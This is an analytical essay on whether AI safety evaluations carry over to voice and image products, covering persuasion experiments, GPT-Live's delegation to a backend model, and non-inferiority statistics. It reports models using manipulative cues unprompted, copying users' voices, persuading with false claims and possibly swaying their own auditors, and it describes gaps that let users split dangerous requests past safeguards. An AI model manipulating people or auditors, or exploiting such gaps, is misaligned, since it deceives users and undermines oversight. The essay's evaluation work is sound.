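*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of AI's persuasive advantage comes from its speed. In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved participants, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the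 AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other rows pool all three experiments. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching did not significantly improve their results.

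The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6). The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the width of the canvassers' interval makes the exact ratio uncertain.

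All four experiments used typed chat. The canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but here participants could not hear or see them. The results are strong evidence that AI out-persuades experts in text, but they don't establish whether it would do so over the telephone.

### What typing speed implies for speech

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and responded in under a second. Under the limits, it averaged 55 words per message and took 92 seconds to respond. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

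The number of checkable claims probably explains the difference in persuasion. The unlimited AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion. Counting only accurate claims gave a weaker relationship, so false claims seem to have persuaded people too. A relationship between group averages doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but the effect of limiting the AI supports that explanation.

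Speech would restrict an AI much less than this experiment did. The limited AI wrote about 36 words a minute because it had to match people who were typing, whereas people speak at around 150. An AI that talked for half of a 14-minute call would say about 1,050 words. The unlimited AI made roughly one claim every 52 words and the limited AI one every 29, so at those rates the voice AI could make between 20 and 36 claims. Thirty-six is nearly as many as the unlimited AI made in text, although a listener might not take them all in.

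Human persuaders would also be faster in voice than in text. The debaters typed 54 words in about 95 seconds, but they could speak as fast as an AI. A voice model might therefore persuade people about as much as a text model does, yet lose most of its lead over human experts. The model would then seem less dangerous in voice on a test that compares AI with human speakers, as OpenAI's voice study did, but it might not on a test that compares AI with printed arguments.

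The number of claims may also affect what people do less than what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour. In a second experiment, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.85) but not with behaviour (−0.16). If a voice puts emotional pressure on people to act, a text-based test of their opinions could miss it.

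### Experiments with spoken AI

A direct test would randomly assign people to type or talk to the same model about the same subject. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 32 people in a text group and 24 in an audio group. Both groups moved significantly further towards GPT-5's position than a control group. The published totals imply that the control group had only nine people.

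These groups are too small to show whether speech persuades more than text. A comparison of 24 people with 32 would reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, and a developer could not safely ignore much smaller differences. In the audio group, software transcribed what each participant said, GPT-5 wrote a reply, and another model read it aloud, so the experiment did not test a real-time voice model. GPT-5 could not respond to participants' tone because it received only the transcribed words. Participants could also reread the argument in the transcript, and no clip lasted more than 30 seconds. The experiment shows that a text model can still persuade when another model reads its words aloud, which is a reason not to assume that voice is safe.

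*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their political views. The researchers gave the agents the same prompt and randomly assigned each a male or female voice. The voice's gender made no overall difference to persuasion, but female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. A developer that tests one voice on one set of topics could therefore get a misleading score. The experiment compared only voices, so it does not show whether calls are more persuasive than typed chats.

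Research on human speakers suggests that a voice and face add little to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study by Wittenberg and others that found political video only slightly more persuasive than text. They also cite an experiment by Santoro and others in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These results weaken the arguments that emotion and rapport make voice more persuasive, but neither study tested an AI that can adjust its tone throughout a long call.

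GPT-4o's results weakly suggest that the effects of spoken persuasion fade faster than those of typed persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of typed conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. In OpenAI's voice study, the effect of conversations was only 0.8 percent after a week. However, the first study measured views on policy issues while the second measured party preference, and the voice effect may have been small from the start.

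This evidence makes a very large advantage for voice unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Comparisons of different developers' models don't help settle this, because those tests also use text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in typed conversations.

### Imitating a voice the listener knows

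Voice can also persuade by imitating the sound of someone the listener trusts, which text cannot do. Hackenburg and colleagues matched people with strangers, but note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. A caller who sounds like a relative or an employer could exploit such a relationship without making a good argument.

OpenAI recognised that GPT-4o's voice generation could increase fraud through impersonation. During testing, the model occasionally copied the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI restricted the product to preset voices it had made with actors, and added a classifier that blocks the output if the voice changes. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voice.

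Neither a text persuasion score nor a score for a preset voice covers a product that lets customers supply their own voices, because the added danger comes from listeners being wrong about who is speaking. Impersonation usually harms one person or company at a time, so it would count towards a severe-risk threshold only if attackers could use it on a very large scale or against someone who controls a critical system.

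### Why OpenAI no longer gives a persuasion verdict

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI took up persuasion again in May 2026, in the document it wrote to meet its legal duties. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It says that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing beforehand. OpenAI therefore has no current persuasion verdict on a parent model that could be applied to a new voice model.

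OpenAI has a reasonable argument for monitoring. An influence operation needs many accounts and a way to reach people, and a developer may be able to detect signs of both across its service. A score from one conversation reveals little about either. Work by Hackenburg and colleagues supports part of this argument. They note that few people outside a paid study would discuss politics with an AI for 14 minutes, and that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass campaigns. When they surveyed participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

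The same researchers also warn that highly persuasive AI could give more influence to whoever controls the best models, and that a model with harmful aims could sway the people responsible for auditing it. Participants were also poor at recognising falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

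Monitoring cannot replace a capability test for these risks. It detects an operation only after the operation has begun, and a model that persuades its own auditors may leave no pattern of customer misuse to detect. OpenAI would learn from a test before release how much harm an undetected operation could do, and so how good the monitoring has to be. Testing is also easier to justify now than when OpenAI dropped the category, because the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters began six months after that.

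### How Google tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation level exploratory, but still tests models against it. In November 2025, it reported results for Gemini 3 Pro from 610 participants in the UK. Of these, 421 had a multi-turn conversation with a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google measured changes in belief on a numerical scale, and changes in behaviour by whether people were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

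On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. It was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google reported that the results did not come near its alert thresholds. Google doesn't mention spoken conversations, and its description of a chatbot and flashcards suggests that participants typed.

Google also measured how often the model tried to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeded. It analysed conversations from the human study and others in which a second chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when Google had not told it to persuade anyone, but Google found no evidence that this made it more effective. If all these conversations were in writing, the test could not have detected manipulation through tone of voice, such as sounding hurt when the user disagrees.

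The risk verdict that Google's voice products inherit depends on results like these. A comparison of general capability, such as the one Google made for Flash Live, is a poor guide to manipulation risk, because a weaker model could gain more persuasive power from a warm voice and quick replies than it loses from weaker reasoning. Google does not publish the alert threshold as a number, so outsiders cannot judge how much more persuasive voice could be than text before the inherited verdict no longer held.

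## Features that pass work to another model

OpenAI built its GPT-Live voice models to keep a conversation going while they pass harder requests to a stronger text model (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). OpenAI calls this delegation and calls the stronger model the backend. At launch in July, the backend was GPT-5.5 Instant for quick answers and GPT-5.5 Thinking for the two slower settings.

Delegation lets a voice product do much more. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 substantially outperformed Advanced Voice Mode on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Most of the added ability presumably comes from GPT-5.5. The product can therefore inherit GPT-5.5's catastrophic-risk verdict more directly, because it uses the tested model itself rather than a descendant of it.

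### The path of one spoken request

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT Voice to check recent papers and explain why a cell culture has turned cloudy. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes most of the path such a request takes, and the GPT-Live system card describes the safeguards. The word "inferred" marks what OpenAI has not confirmed for ChatGPT.

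1. When the call starts, a server opens a session with the backend and loads the conversation so far.
2. The user's speech streams into the voice model. The server also works out who said what from partial transcripts and timing, because parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure need separate messages. OpenAI checks the user's input as the call unfolds. Inferred: some of these checks read the transcript and not the sound.
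3. The voice model answers, refuses or delegates. Its own safety training acts here. This question needs a search, so the model delegates it.
4. The backend receives the task. Inferred: it gets a written version of the recent conversation, perhaps with a message composed by the voice model.
5. The backend searches, reasons, and then answers or refuses. Its safety training and its other safeguards act here. Inferred: these include the classifiers that, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, look for hazardous information in requests to GPT-5 and later models.
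6. The answer goes back to the voice model. Inferred from OpenAI's documentation for developers: it arrives as text, and the voice model rewords it.
7. The voice model speaks while OpenAI checks its output. The system can steer or interrupt the answer, or end the call. OpenAI can also act against the user's account.

### The Preparedness verdict

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered the two voice models on their own, with delegation off, and concluded that High capability was not plausible for either of them in any of the three tracked categories. The OpenAI card then treats each category differently:

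- In biology and chemistry, GPT-Live can use OpenAI's flagship models, and it inherits their safeguards. OpenAI also built monitors that may end a call when they detect a potentially harmful conversation, or degrade the service for repeated abuse. It takes action against individual users where necessary.
- In cybersecurity, delegated work receives the safeguards of the model that does it. The voice models themselves cannot execute code and lack broad access to tools of their own, so OpenAI considers their risk highly constrained at launch. It promises to reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools.
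- In AI self-improvement, OpenAI ran no capability tests, because both voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking across several intelligence evaluations.

The last of these is the "less capable" argument again, which holds only if GPT-5.5 Thinking is itself below High. It very likely is, since OpenAI placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High in this category a day later.

OpenAI published no biology or cyberattack scores for either voice model with delegation off. It ran the card's safety evaluations with delegation on, to match the product people use. The published scores, including the refusal scores for speech, therefore describe a different configuration from the capability verdict. A model built for fast conversation probably knows much less than GPT-5.5, but outsiders have no scores to check how far below High it is.

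### What the backend knows about the request

If the voice model cannot give dangerous help by itself, the dangerous knowledge has to come from the backend, where safeguards can block it before it reaches the user. That is an advantage of the design, but testing the voice model alone does not show that the pair is safe. The pair has access to all of the backend's knowledge, so its safety depends on whether the backend's safeguards work as well on delegated requests as on typed ones.

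This depends first on how much of the conversation the backend receives. OpenAI's developer documentation describes two arrangements. In one, GPT-Live supplies the conversation context to a model that OpenAI hosts. In the other, the developer's software builds each request from transcripts and controls how much history to include. An earlier link between OpenAI's voice models and its programming product Codex apparently passed on only a delegation message, until OpenAI changed the code to add the transcript.

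The difference matters when the user's purpose is what makes a request dangerous. Suppose someone says they want to make people ill, then asks how to keep a bacterial culture alive. If the voice model passes on only the question, the backend receives what looks like an ordinary laboratory query. This can happen without any deception, because short summaries leave things out.

With invented figures, suppose the backend wrongly answers 3 percent of dangerous requests when it sees the purpose and 40 percent when it doesn't. If the handoff loses the purpose one time in ten, the overall failure rate is

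0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%

The rate has more than doubled, although the backend is unchanged. The voice model would prevent some of these failures by refusing requests. OpenAI has not published how often a handoff loses the purpose of a request.

Sending the backend a full, accurate transcript would solve much of this problem. Transcription errors may do less harm here than in a system where the voice model answers everything. A garbled pathogen name may slip past a filter, but a backend working from the same text also lacks the correct name, which it would need to answer the request. This protection is lost if the voice model recognized the name from the audio and wrote it correctly in its message to the backend.

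A user could also split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless one at a time. People can do this in typed chat too, so it makes GPT-Live more dangerous than GPT-5.5 only if the backend receives less of the history during a call than in typed chat. OpenAI keeps the backend's session open throughout the conversation, which should help it connect related requests.

### What the voice model does with the answer

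The voice model may change a safe answer from the backend before the user hears it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the voice model is "trained to paraphrase" results that developers send it to say aloud. A paraphrase can drop a warning or change a quantity. For a dangerous protocol, such mistakes would probably make the help less useful, because a novice who hears the wrong concentration is likely to fail. Still, the backend's refusal scores do not cover the voice model's wording.

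The voice model can also answer follow-up questions without consulting the backend. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* gives developers a template in which the model does not delegate if it can answer from the conversation or from a result that is still current. A user might receive three harmless answers and then ask how they fit together. If the voice model replies from the conversation alone, the backend does not receive that question and so cannot refuse it.

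The Safety Advisory Group's finding limits this risk because a weaker voice model has little dangerous knowledge to add, but the finding doesn't cover what the model can do with knowledge the backend has supplied. Developers can send the voice model background information that it is not supposed to read out, but OpenAI warns that this channel "is not a secrecy boundary" and can influence later speech. A developer who wants to withhold part of an answer must remove that part before the answer reaches the voice model.

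### Monitors and account enforcement

OpenAI's monitors address many of these objections. They follow the spoken conversation, so they could detect a purpose lost in the handoff or a dangerous answer that the voice model assembled from harmless parts. OpenAI can also act against the accounts of people who spread a project over several calls, which a check on a single answer would miss.

However, the transcripts add their own delay to a live call. Uberti and Malkani explain that if the server settles on the wording of a message too early, it produces fragments, and if it waits, it delays every feature that depends on the transcript. A monitor that uses these transcripts must either judge an unfinished sentence or risk reacting after the user has heard the answer.

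Ending a call also protects less when the backend acts instead of answering, because an unheard answer does no harm but an agent may keep working. In OpenAI's developer service, interrupting the speech or redirecting the voice model does not stop backend work, so the developer's software has to cancel it. The card does not state whether the monitors that end a ChatGPT call also stop the work the caller started.

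This became more important on 23 July, fifteen days after OpenAI published the card. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* that the feature now worked in the desktop app and with Codex, where a user can start several tasks in one conversation and keep talking while agents carry them out. Uberti and Malkani add that users can control their computers by voice.

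Whether this triggered the promised reassessment depends on how one reads the promise. If the new tools belong entirely to the agents, the voice models still cannot run code and the card's description of them remains true. But a person speaking to the product can now set off far more actions than at launch, and the promise was presumably about that risk. OpenAI may have made the reassessment before the desktop launch, and its *Deployment safety* index lists a later card for GPT-Live-1.1.

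### When the backend changes

OpenAI said at launch that it would continuously update the model behind GPT-Live. On 6 August it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with newer models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update, so GPT-Live's quick backend probably changed too. Inheritance through delegation handles such changes fairly well, because a stronger backend comes with its own safeguards. The handoff may still need new tests, because a stronger model can do more with a request that no longer shows its purpose.

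The backend may also run under different settings from those used in its safety tests. OpenAI's engineers adjusted reasoning effort and output limits to get faster replies during calls. Shorter reasoning probably lowers capability, but its effect on refusals is harder to predict. OpenAI recognised a similar problem with GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with more parallel computation. It generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed.

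Since September, developers have been able to choose the backend. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and third-party models as possible choices. The backend can also have a command line and control of a computer. "Inherits the safeguards of the underlying model" therefore means something different for every product, and a poorly protected third-party model may provide almost no safeguards to inherit. The user could have typed to that model anyway, so GPT-Live is responsible only for any risk that speech adds.

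### Image generators that reason and search

ChatGPT Images 2.0 also combines models. In its thinking mode, OpenAI's reasoning system can search the web and turn a short prompt into a picture based on what it finds. OpenAI tested the safeguards with thinking mode on and off, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images, such as sexual or violent ones. It ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced so few violations.

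| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of those, caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by either filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden images that got through, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images than standard mode, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn bad requests into safe ones. But the filters missed 12.5 percent of the forbidden images that remained, compared with 3.9 percent in standard mode, probably because the reasoning model had removed the obvious violations and left the subtle ones. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the whole system was about equally safe in both modes. A developer that assumed the detection rate from standard mode also held in thinking mode would still have overestimated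 how well the filters worked.

The card's Preparedness section does not address this combination. OpenAI set aside cyberattack and AI self-improvement on the grounds that an image model cannot write and run code for those purposes. That reason applies to the model that draws the picture, but not to the reasoning system that can use tools beforehand. OpenAI also does not identify the reasoning model or state, as it did for GPT-Live, that the product inherits that model's safeguards.

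The same gap affects the biology result, which led OpenAI to apply safeguards suited to a High model. OpenAI does not specify in the card whether staff used thinking mode to make the images that an expert judged potentially useful to a novice. If they did, some of the dangerous detail may have come from the reasoning model or the web. OpenAI did test the new biology filter directly, on 772 images, and found its detection comparable to that of the live text filters.

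For the next version, OpenAI replaced part of the argument with a test. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how staff adapted biology and cyberattack questions written for language models. They told the image model to draw its working and its final answer, then graded only the final answer in the picture. Neither of the two new image models crossed the High threshold in either category. OpenAI kept the High-level biology safeguards as a precaution and again dismissed the risk of AI self-improvement because image models are limited in what they can do with code.

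This is better evidence about cyberattack than the earlier argument, although OpenAI published no scores. But a model that has to draw its reasoning inside a picture is at an unusual disadvantage, and the card doesn't mention web search or a separate model that reasons first. Spoken answers in mathematics were far better when GPT-5 did the reasoning. Similarly, testing an image model alone may understate what it can draw when a stronger model supplies the answer.

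The new test also differs from the one that raised concern about Images 2.0. It measures whether a drawn answer is correct, whereas in the earlier test an expert judged whether pictures such as infographics could help a novice. OpenAI lists more accurate infographics among the improvements in Images 2.5, so it has good reason to keep the biology safeguards even though the result was below High.

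## Running the parent's tests through the new modality

The easiest way to check whether the parent's verdict holds for a derivative is to reuse the parent's test questions, because nobody has to write new ones or recruit new experts. The developer converts each written question into speech or an image, gives the derivative both versions, and compares the answers question by question. This shows whether the derivative answers or refuses differently when the same words are spoken or shown in an image. Finding out whether a spoken answer helps a novice more than a written one still requires trials with people.

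### How OpenAI converted GPT-4o's tests

OpenAI used this method for GPT-4o in 2024. It converted the prompts with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, and scored transcripts of the spoken replies with the classifier it already used for text. Code and equations convert badly to speech, and synthetic voices may not represent real users. OpenAI also acknowledged that errors in the synthetic speech may cause some wrong answers, and that transcripts omit background noise, sound effects and changes of voice in the model's replies. OpenAI needed separate classifiers to detect these features.

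Synthetic voices may affect scores. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), audio models acting as safety judges rated harmless conversations slightly but consistently safer when a speech system had re-created the recordings.

In an appendix, OpenAI compared the GPT-4o model it was already selling with the new voice model, which it tested in both text and audio. The best possible score is 1.

| Test | Existing GPT-4o, text | Voice model, text | Voice model, audio |
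|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Avoids needless refusals | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Avoids unsafe answers on non-violent crime | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

This is a better design than comparing the parent in text with the voice model in audio. The two text columns show the effect of changing the model, and the two voice-model columns show the effect of changing the channel. Compared with the parent's text result on non-violent crime, the voice model did slightly worse in text but better in audio, so comparing only the outer columns would have hidden the decline in text.

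Audio scored as well as text or better in the appendix, but worse in the main part of the card, at 0.93 to text's 0.95. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy or say how many prompts it used for either result. Most likely the two results came from different prompts, in which case the choice of prompts determined whether text or audio looked safer.

Google DeepMind did half of this comparison for Flash Live. It synthesised audio for the travel-booking test, which originally used text, and kept the original scoring method. It published no score for Flash Live on the text version, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the model lost when the input changed from text to audio.

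### Making a fair pair of questions

Many written questions need rewriting before a speech system can read them aloud. To turn written reasoning tests into spoken ones, Lin and colleagues used one model to screen out unsuitable questions and another to rewrite the rest, for example by changing "≥" to "greater than or equal to". A third model scored each rewrite and rejected those that did not preserve the reasoning. The researchers kept 2,931 of about 22,000 questions, or 13 percent. They dropped some of the others for reasons other than being hard to say.

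The result of a converted test applies only to the questions that remain after conversion. In biology, these might include most of the plain-language questions about troubleshooting. Few cyberattack questions may be left, because so much of the material is code. A developer should therefore publish the share of questions it dropped from each test.

The developer also has to check the recordings. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), speech-recognition software reproduced the script exactly for 98.4 percent of synthetic clips and 95.2 percent of those with added noise, and the researchers then corrected the mismatches. A pair can also fail because one version contains more information. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports that one model scored 34.3 points higher in speech than in text on a set of reasoning questions, partly because the recordings contained acoustic cues missing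 from the text.

Testing the model on a machine transcript of each recording, as well as on the correct transcript and the audio, can help show why its score drops. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored 0.562 on one task with a correct transcript, 0.518 with a machine transcript and 0.484 with audio. Misheard words may therefore explain about half of the drop, though the comparison also changes how the model receives the question.

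In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as images of black text on a white background, and as a mix of the two. They left out long questions and mathematical typesetting code, asked each model to transcribe the images, and analysed the questions it transcribed perfectly. The most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answer to all three versions only 90.7 percent of the time.

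Average scores can hide this inconsistency. On a set of simultaneous equations, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 48.0 percent right in text and 48.7 percent right as images, yet gave the same answer in all three forms only 24.7 percent of the time. The inconsistency matters for a capability verdict because a user whose typed question fails can send a screenshot instead. Another open model, Phi-4, solved 76.5 percent of school mathematics problems in text and only 54.5 percent as images, but 85.9 percent in at least one of the three forms. Adding a modality can therefore let a user solve more problems even if the model performs worse in it.

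Part of that gain may come from making more attempts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) ran an unmodified model twice on 40 hard problems at an ordinary level of randomness, and the two runs were both correct or both incorrect on only 31 of them. A developer should therefore also run the text version twice, and check whether the text and speech results differ more often than the two text results do.

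Images of printed words also test image input only partially. Models refuse harmful words in an image almost as often as typed ones, but they refuse harmful pictures much less often. A developer that only turns its text questions into images would miss most of that weakness.

### Separate runs for capability and safeguards

A converted capability test should use a version of the derivative that does not refuse, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4o's biology capabilities in text. The developer must also use the same reasoning setting, tools, time limit and number of attempts in both channels. Google DeepMind published results for Flash Live, measured by the outside firm Artificial Analysis, in which the audio reasoning score was 25.4 points higher at the high reasoning setting than at the minimal one. If the text version had more time to reason, the developer could mistake that advantage for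 a weakness in speech.

Lin and colleagues instead compared voice products with strong text models, because a voice model is still built for speed when people type to it. That comparison helps judge whether the product is weaker than its parent. To isolate the effect of the channel, the developer has to run the same derivative in both voice and text.

A safeguard test should run with the refusals, filters and monitors switched on, as they will be for customers. It should score what the product does rather than whether the model can recognise danger. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on typed English prompts designed to get past refusals. The model labelled 78.4 percent of the prompts as unsafe but refused only 17.4 percent of them.

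A misheard question counts as a failure in a capability test but can pass for safe behaviour in a safeguard test. *Omni-SafetyBench* therefore calculates the rates of refusals and successful attacks using only requests that the model understood. A developer should report these rates alongside the rates for all requests.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose OpenAI had used 500 prompts in each channel to get GPT-4o's scores of 0.95 and 0.93. The sample size is invented. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

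√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 500) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the audio score minus the text score runs from −4.9 to +0.9 points. It includes zero, so a developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But it also includes a loss of 4.9 points, which would nearly double the rate of unsafe answers.

With a smaller test of 50 prompts per channel, the interval would widen to −11.3 to +7.3 points, and the difference would look even less significant. A developer that treated non-significance as proof of safety could therefore improve its chances of passing by testing less. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant result is consistent with both equivalence and too small a sample.

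### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new channel is unacceptably worse, and requires the data to rule this out. The developer first sets a margin Δ, the largest loss it would accept. Let *p*ₐ be the true rate of safe answers in audio and *p*ₜ the rate in text. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the test for comparing a candidate model with a reference model. Applied to speech and text, its hypotheses are:

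- Null hypothesis: *p*ₐ − *p*ₜ ≤ −Δ. Audio is worse by at least the margin.
- Alternative: *p*ₐ − *p*ₜ > −Δ. Any loss is smaller than the margin.

The channel passes if the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the difference is above −Δ. For GPT-4o with 500 prompts per channel, the bound is

−2 − (1.645 × 1.5) ≈ −4.5 points.

With a margin of 3 points, audio fails because the results from 500 prompts cannot rule out that it is 3 points worse, though they don't prove that it is. The developer can collect more data, strengthen the safeguards or decline to reuse the parent's verdict.

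The bound is accurate only if the standard error is accurate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the standard error of 1.5 points here were 40 percent too small, the correct figure would be 2.5 points and the lower bound would be about −6.1.

### How many prompts the test needs

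If audio is truly 2 points worse, the test has to distinguish a loss of 2 points from a loss of 3. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the number of prompts per channel is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 7,000.

If both channels were 95 percent safe, about 650 prompts would be enough, because the true difference would be a full 3 points below the allowed limit. If audio were at least 3 points worse, a larger sample would not help it pass.

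Pairing results by question can reduce these numbers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question rather than comparing two averages. If both versions of a model tend to fail on the same questions, much of the random variation cancels out. The invented results below give the same scores of 95 and 93 percent on 500 prompts.

| | Safe in audio | Unsafe in audio |
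|---|---|---|
| Safe in text | 460 | 15 |
| Unsafe in text | 5 | 20 |

The two channels disagree on only 20 prompts, or 4 percent, so pairing reduces the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.9 and moves the lower bound from −4.5 to −3.5. Audio still fails, but the developer would need about 2,450 prompts instead of 7,000. If text and audio failures were unrelated, the channels would disagree on about 11 percent of prompts and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

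The paired analysis also overturns the earlier finding of no significant difference, although the scores are the same. Audio did worse in 15 of the 20 disagreements. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time, so the difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

To use pairing, the developer must record which text answer belongs with which audio answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the individual results for each condition but did not link them, so it could not run a paired test and called its claim of equivalence "suggestive".

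Recording the same prompts in many voices can't replace adding more prompts, because a prompt that defeats the safeguards in one voice will often do so in another. Fourteen recordings of each of 500 prompts make 7,000 clips, but the clips are not independent tests. Miller found that on one reading test with groups of related questions, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

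### Who should set the margin, and when

A margin of 3 points sounds small beside a score of 95 percent, but it is large beside a failure rate of 5 percent. With GPT-4o's 5 percent of unsafe answers in text and 7 percent in audio, the chance of at least one over ten independent tries is

- in text, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent;
- in audio, 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52 percent.

At the full 3-point margin, the failure rate would be 8 percent, and the chance of at least one failure in ten independent tries would be about 57 percent. Real tries are not independent, since a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time. But people who want dangerous help try repeatedly, so the margin should depend on how many failures the developer can tolerate and how severe they are. Insults and weapons instructions should not have the same margin. A 1-point margin would require about 5,900 prompts per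 channel without pairing, even if audio were exactly as safe as text.

The people who decide whether safeguards are sufficient, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, should choose the margin, ideally with an outside evaluator reviewing it. They should fix it in writing before anyone runs the test, along with the prompts, the grader, the sample size and the statistical method. The team launching the voice product should not choose the margin, because a wider one makes its product easier to release.

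Researchers in other areas of AI evaluation don't always do this. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a 3-point margin that its authors say they chose after seeing the data. For two model sizes, one method gave a *p*-value of 0.051 and another gave 0.041, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. *PRISM* (2026) uses a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the researchers had seen the main results. Both papers disclose this, and neither concerns catastrophic risk. But a developer with a launch date would be more tempted to choose a margin that its product meets.

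Kaplan followed a better practice by fixing a bound of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before his main run. He also included a condition that should have shown no change and others with known losses, to check that the test could tell them apart. A developer could check a safeguards test the same way by including a version of the model with deliberately weakened refusals. If the test does not detect the weakened version, a pass for the voice product is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

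Even a margin fixed in advance can be too wide. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, allows a difference of 10 percentage points. Four models' scores differed by statistically detectable amounts of up to 4.8 points, and *NOLLI* reasonably treats those scores as practically equivalent. For a safeguard that fails 5 percent of the time, the same margin would allow the failure rate to triple.

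Developers can also report the smallest margin their data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. With 500 unpaired prompts, the smallest margin for GPT-4o would be about 4.5 points. Readers who disagree with the developer's margin could then apply their own.

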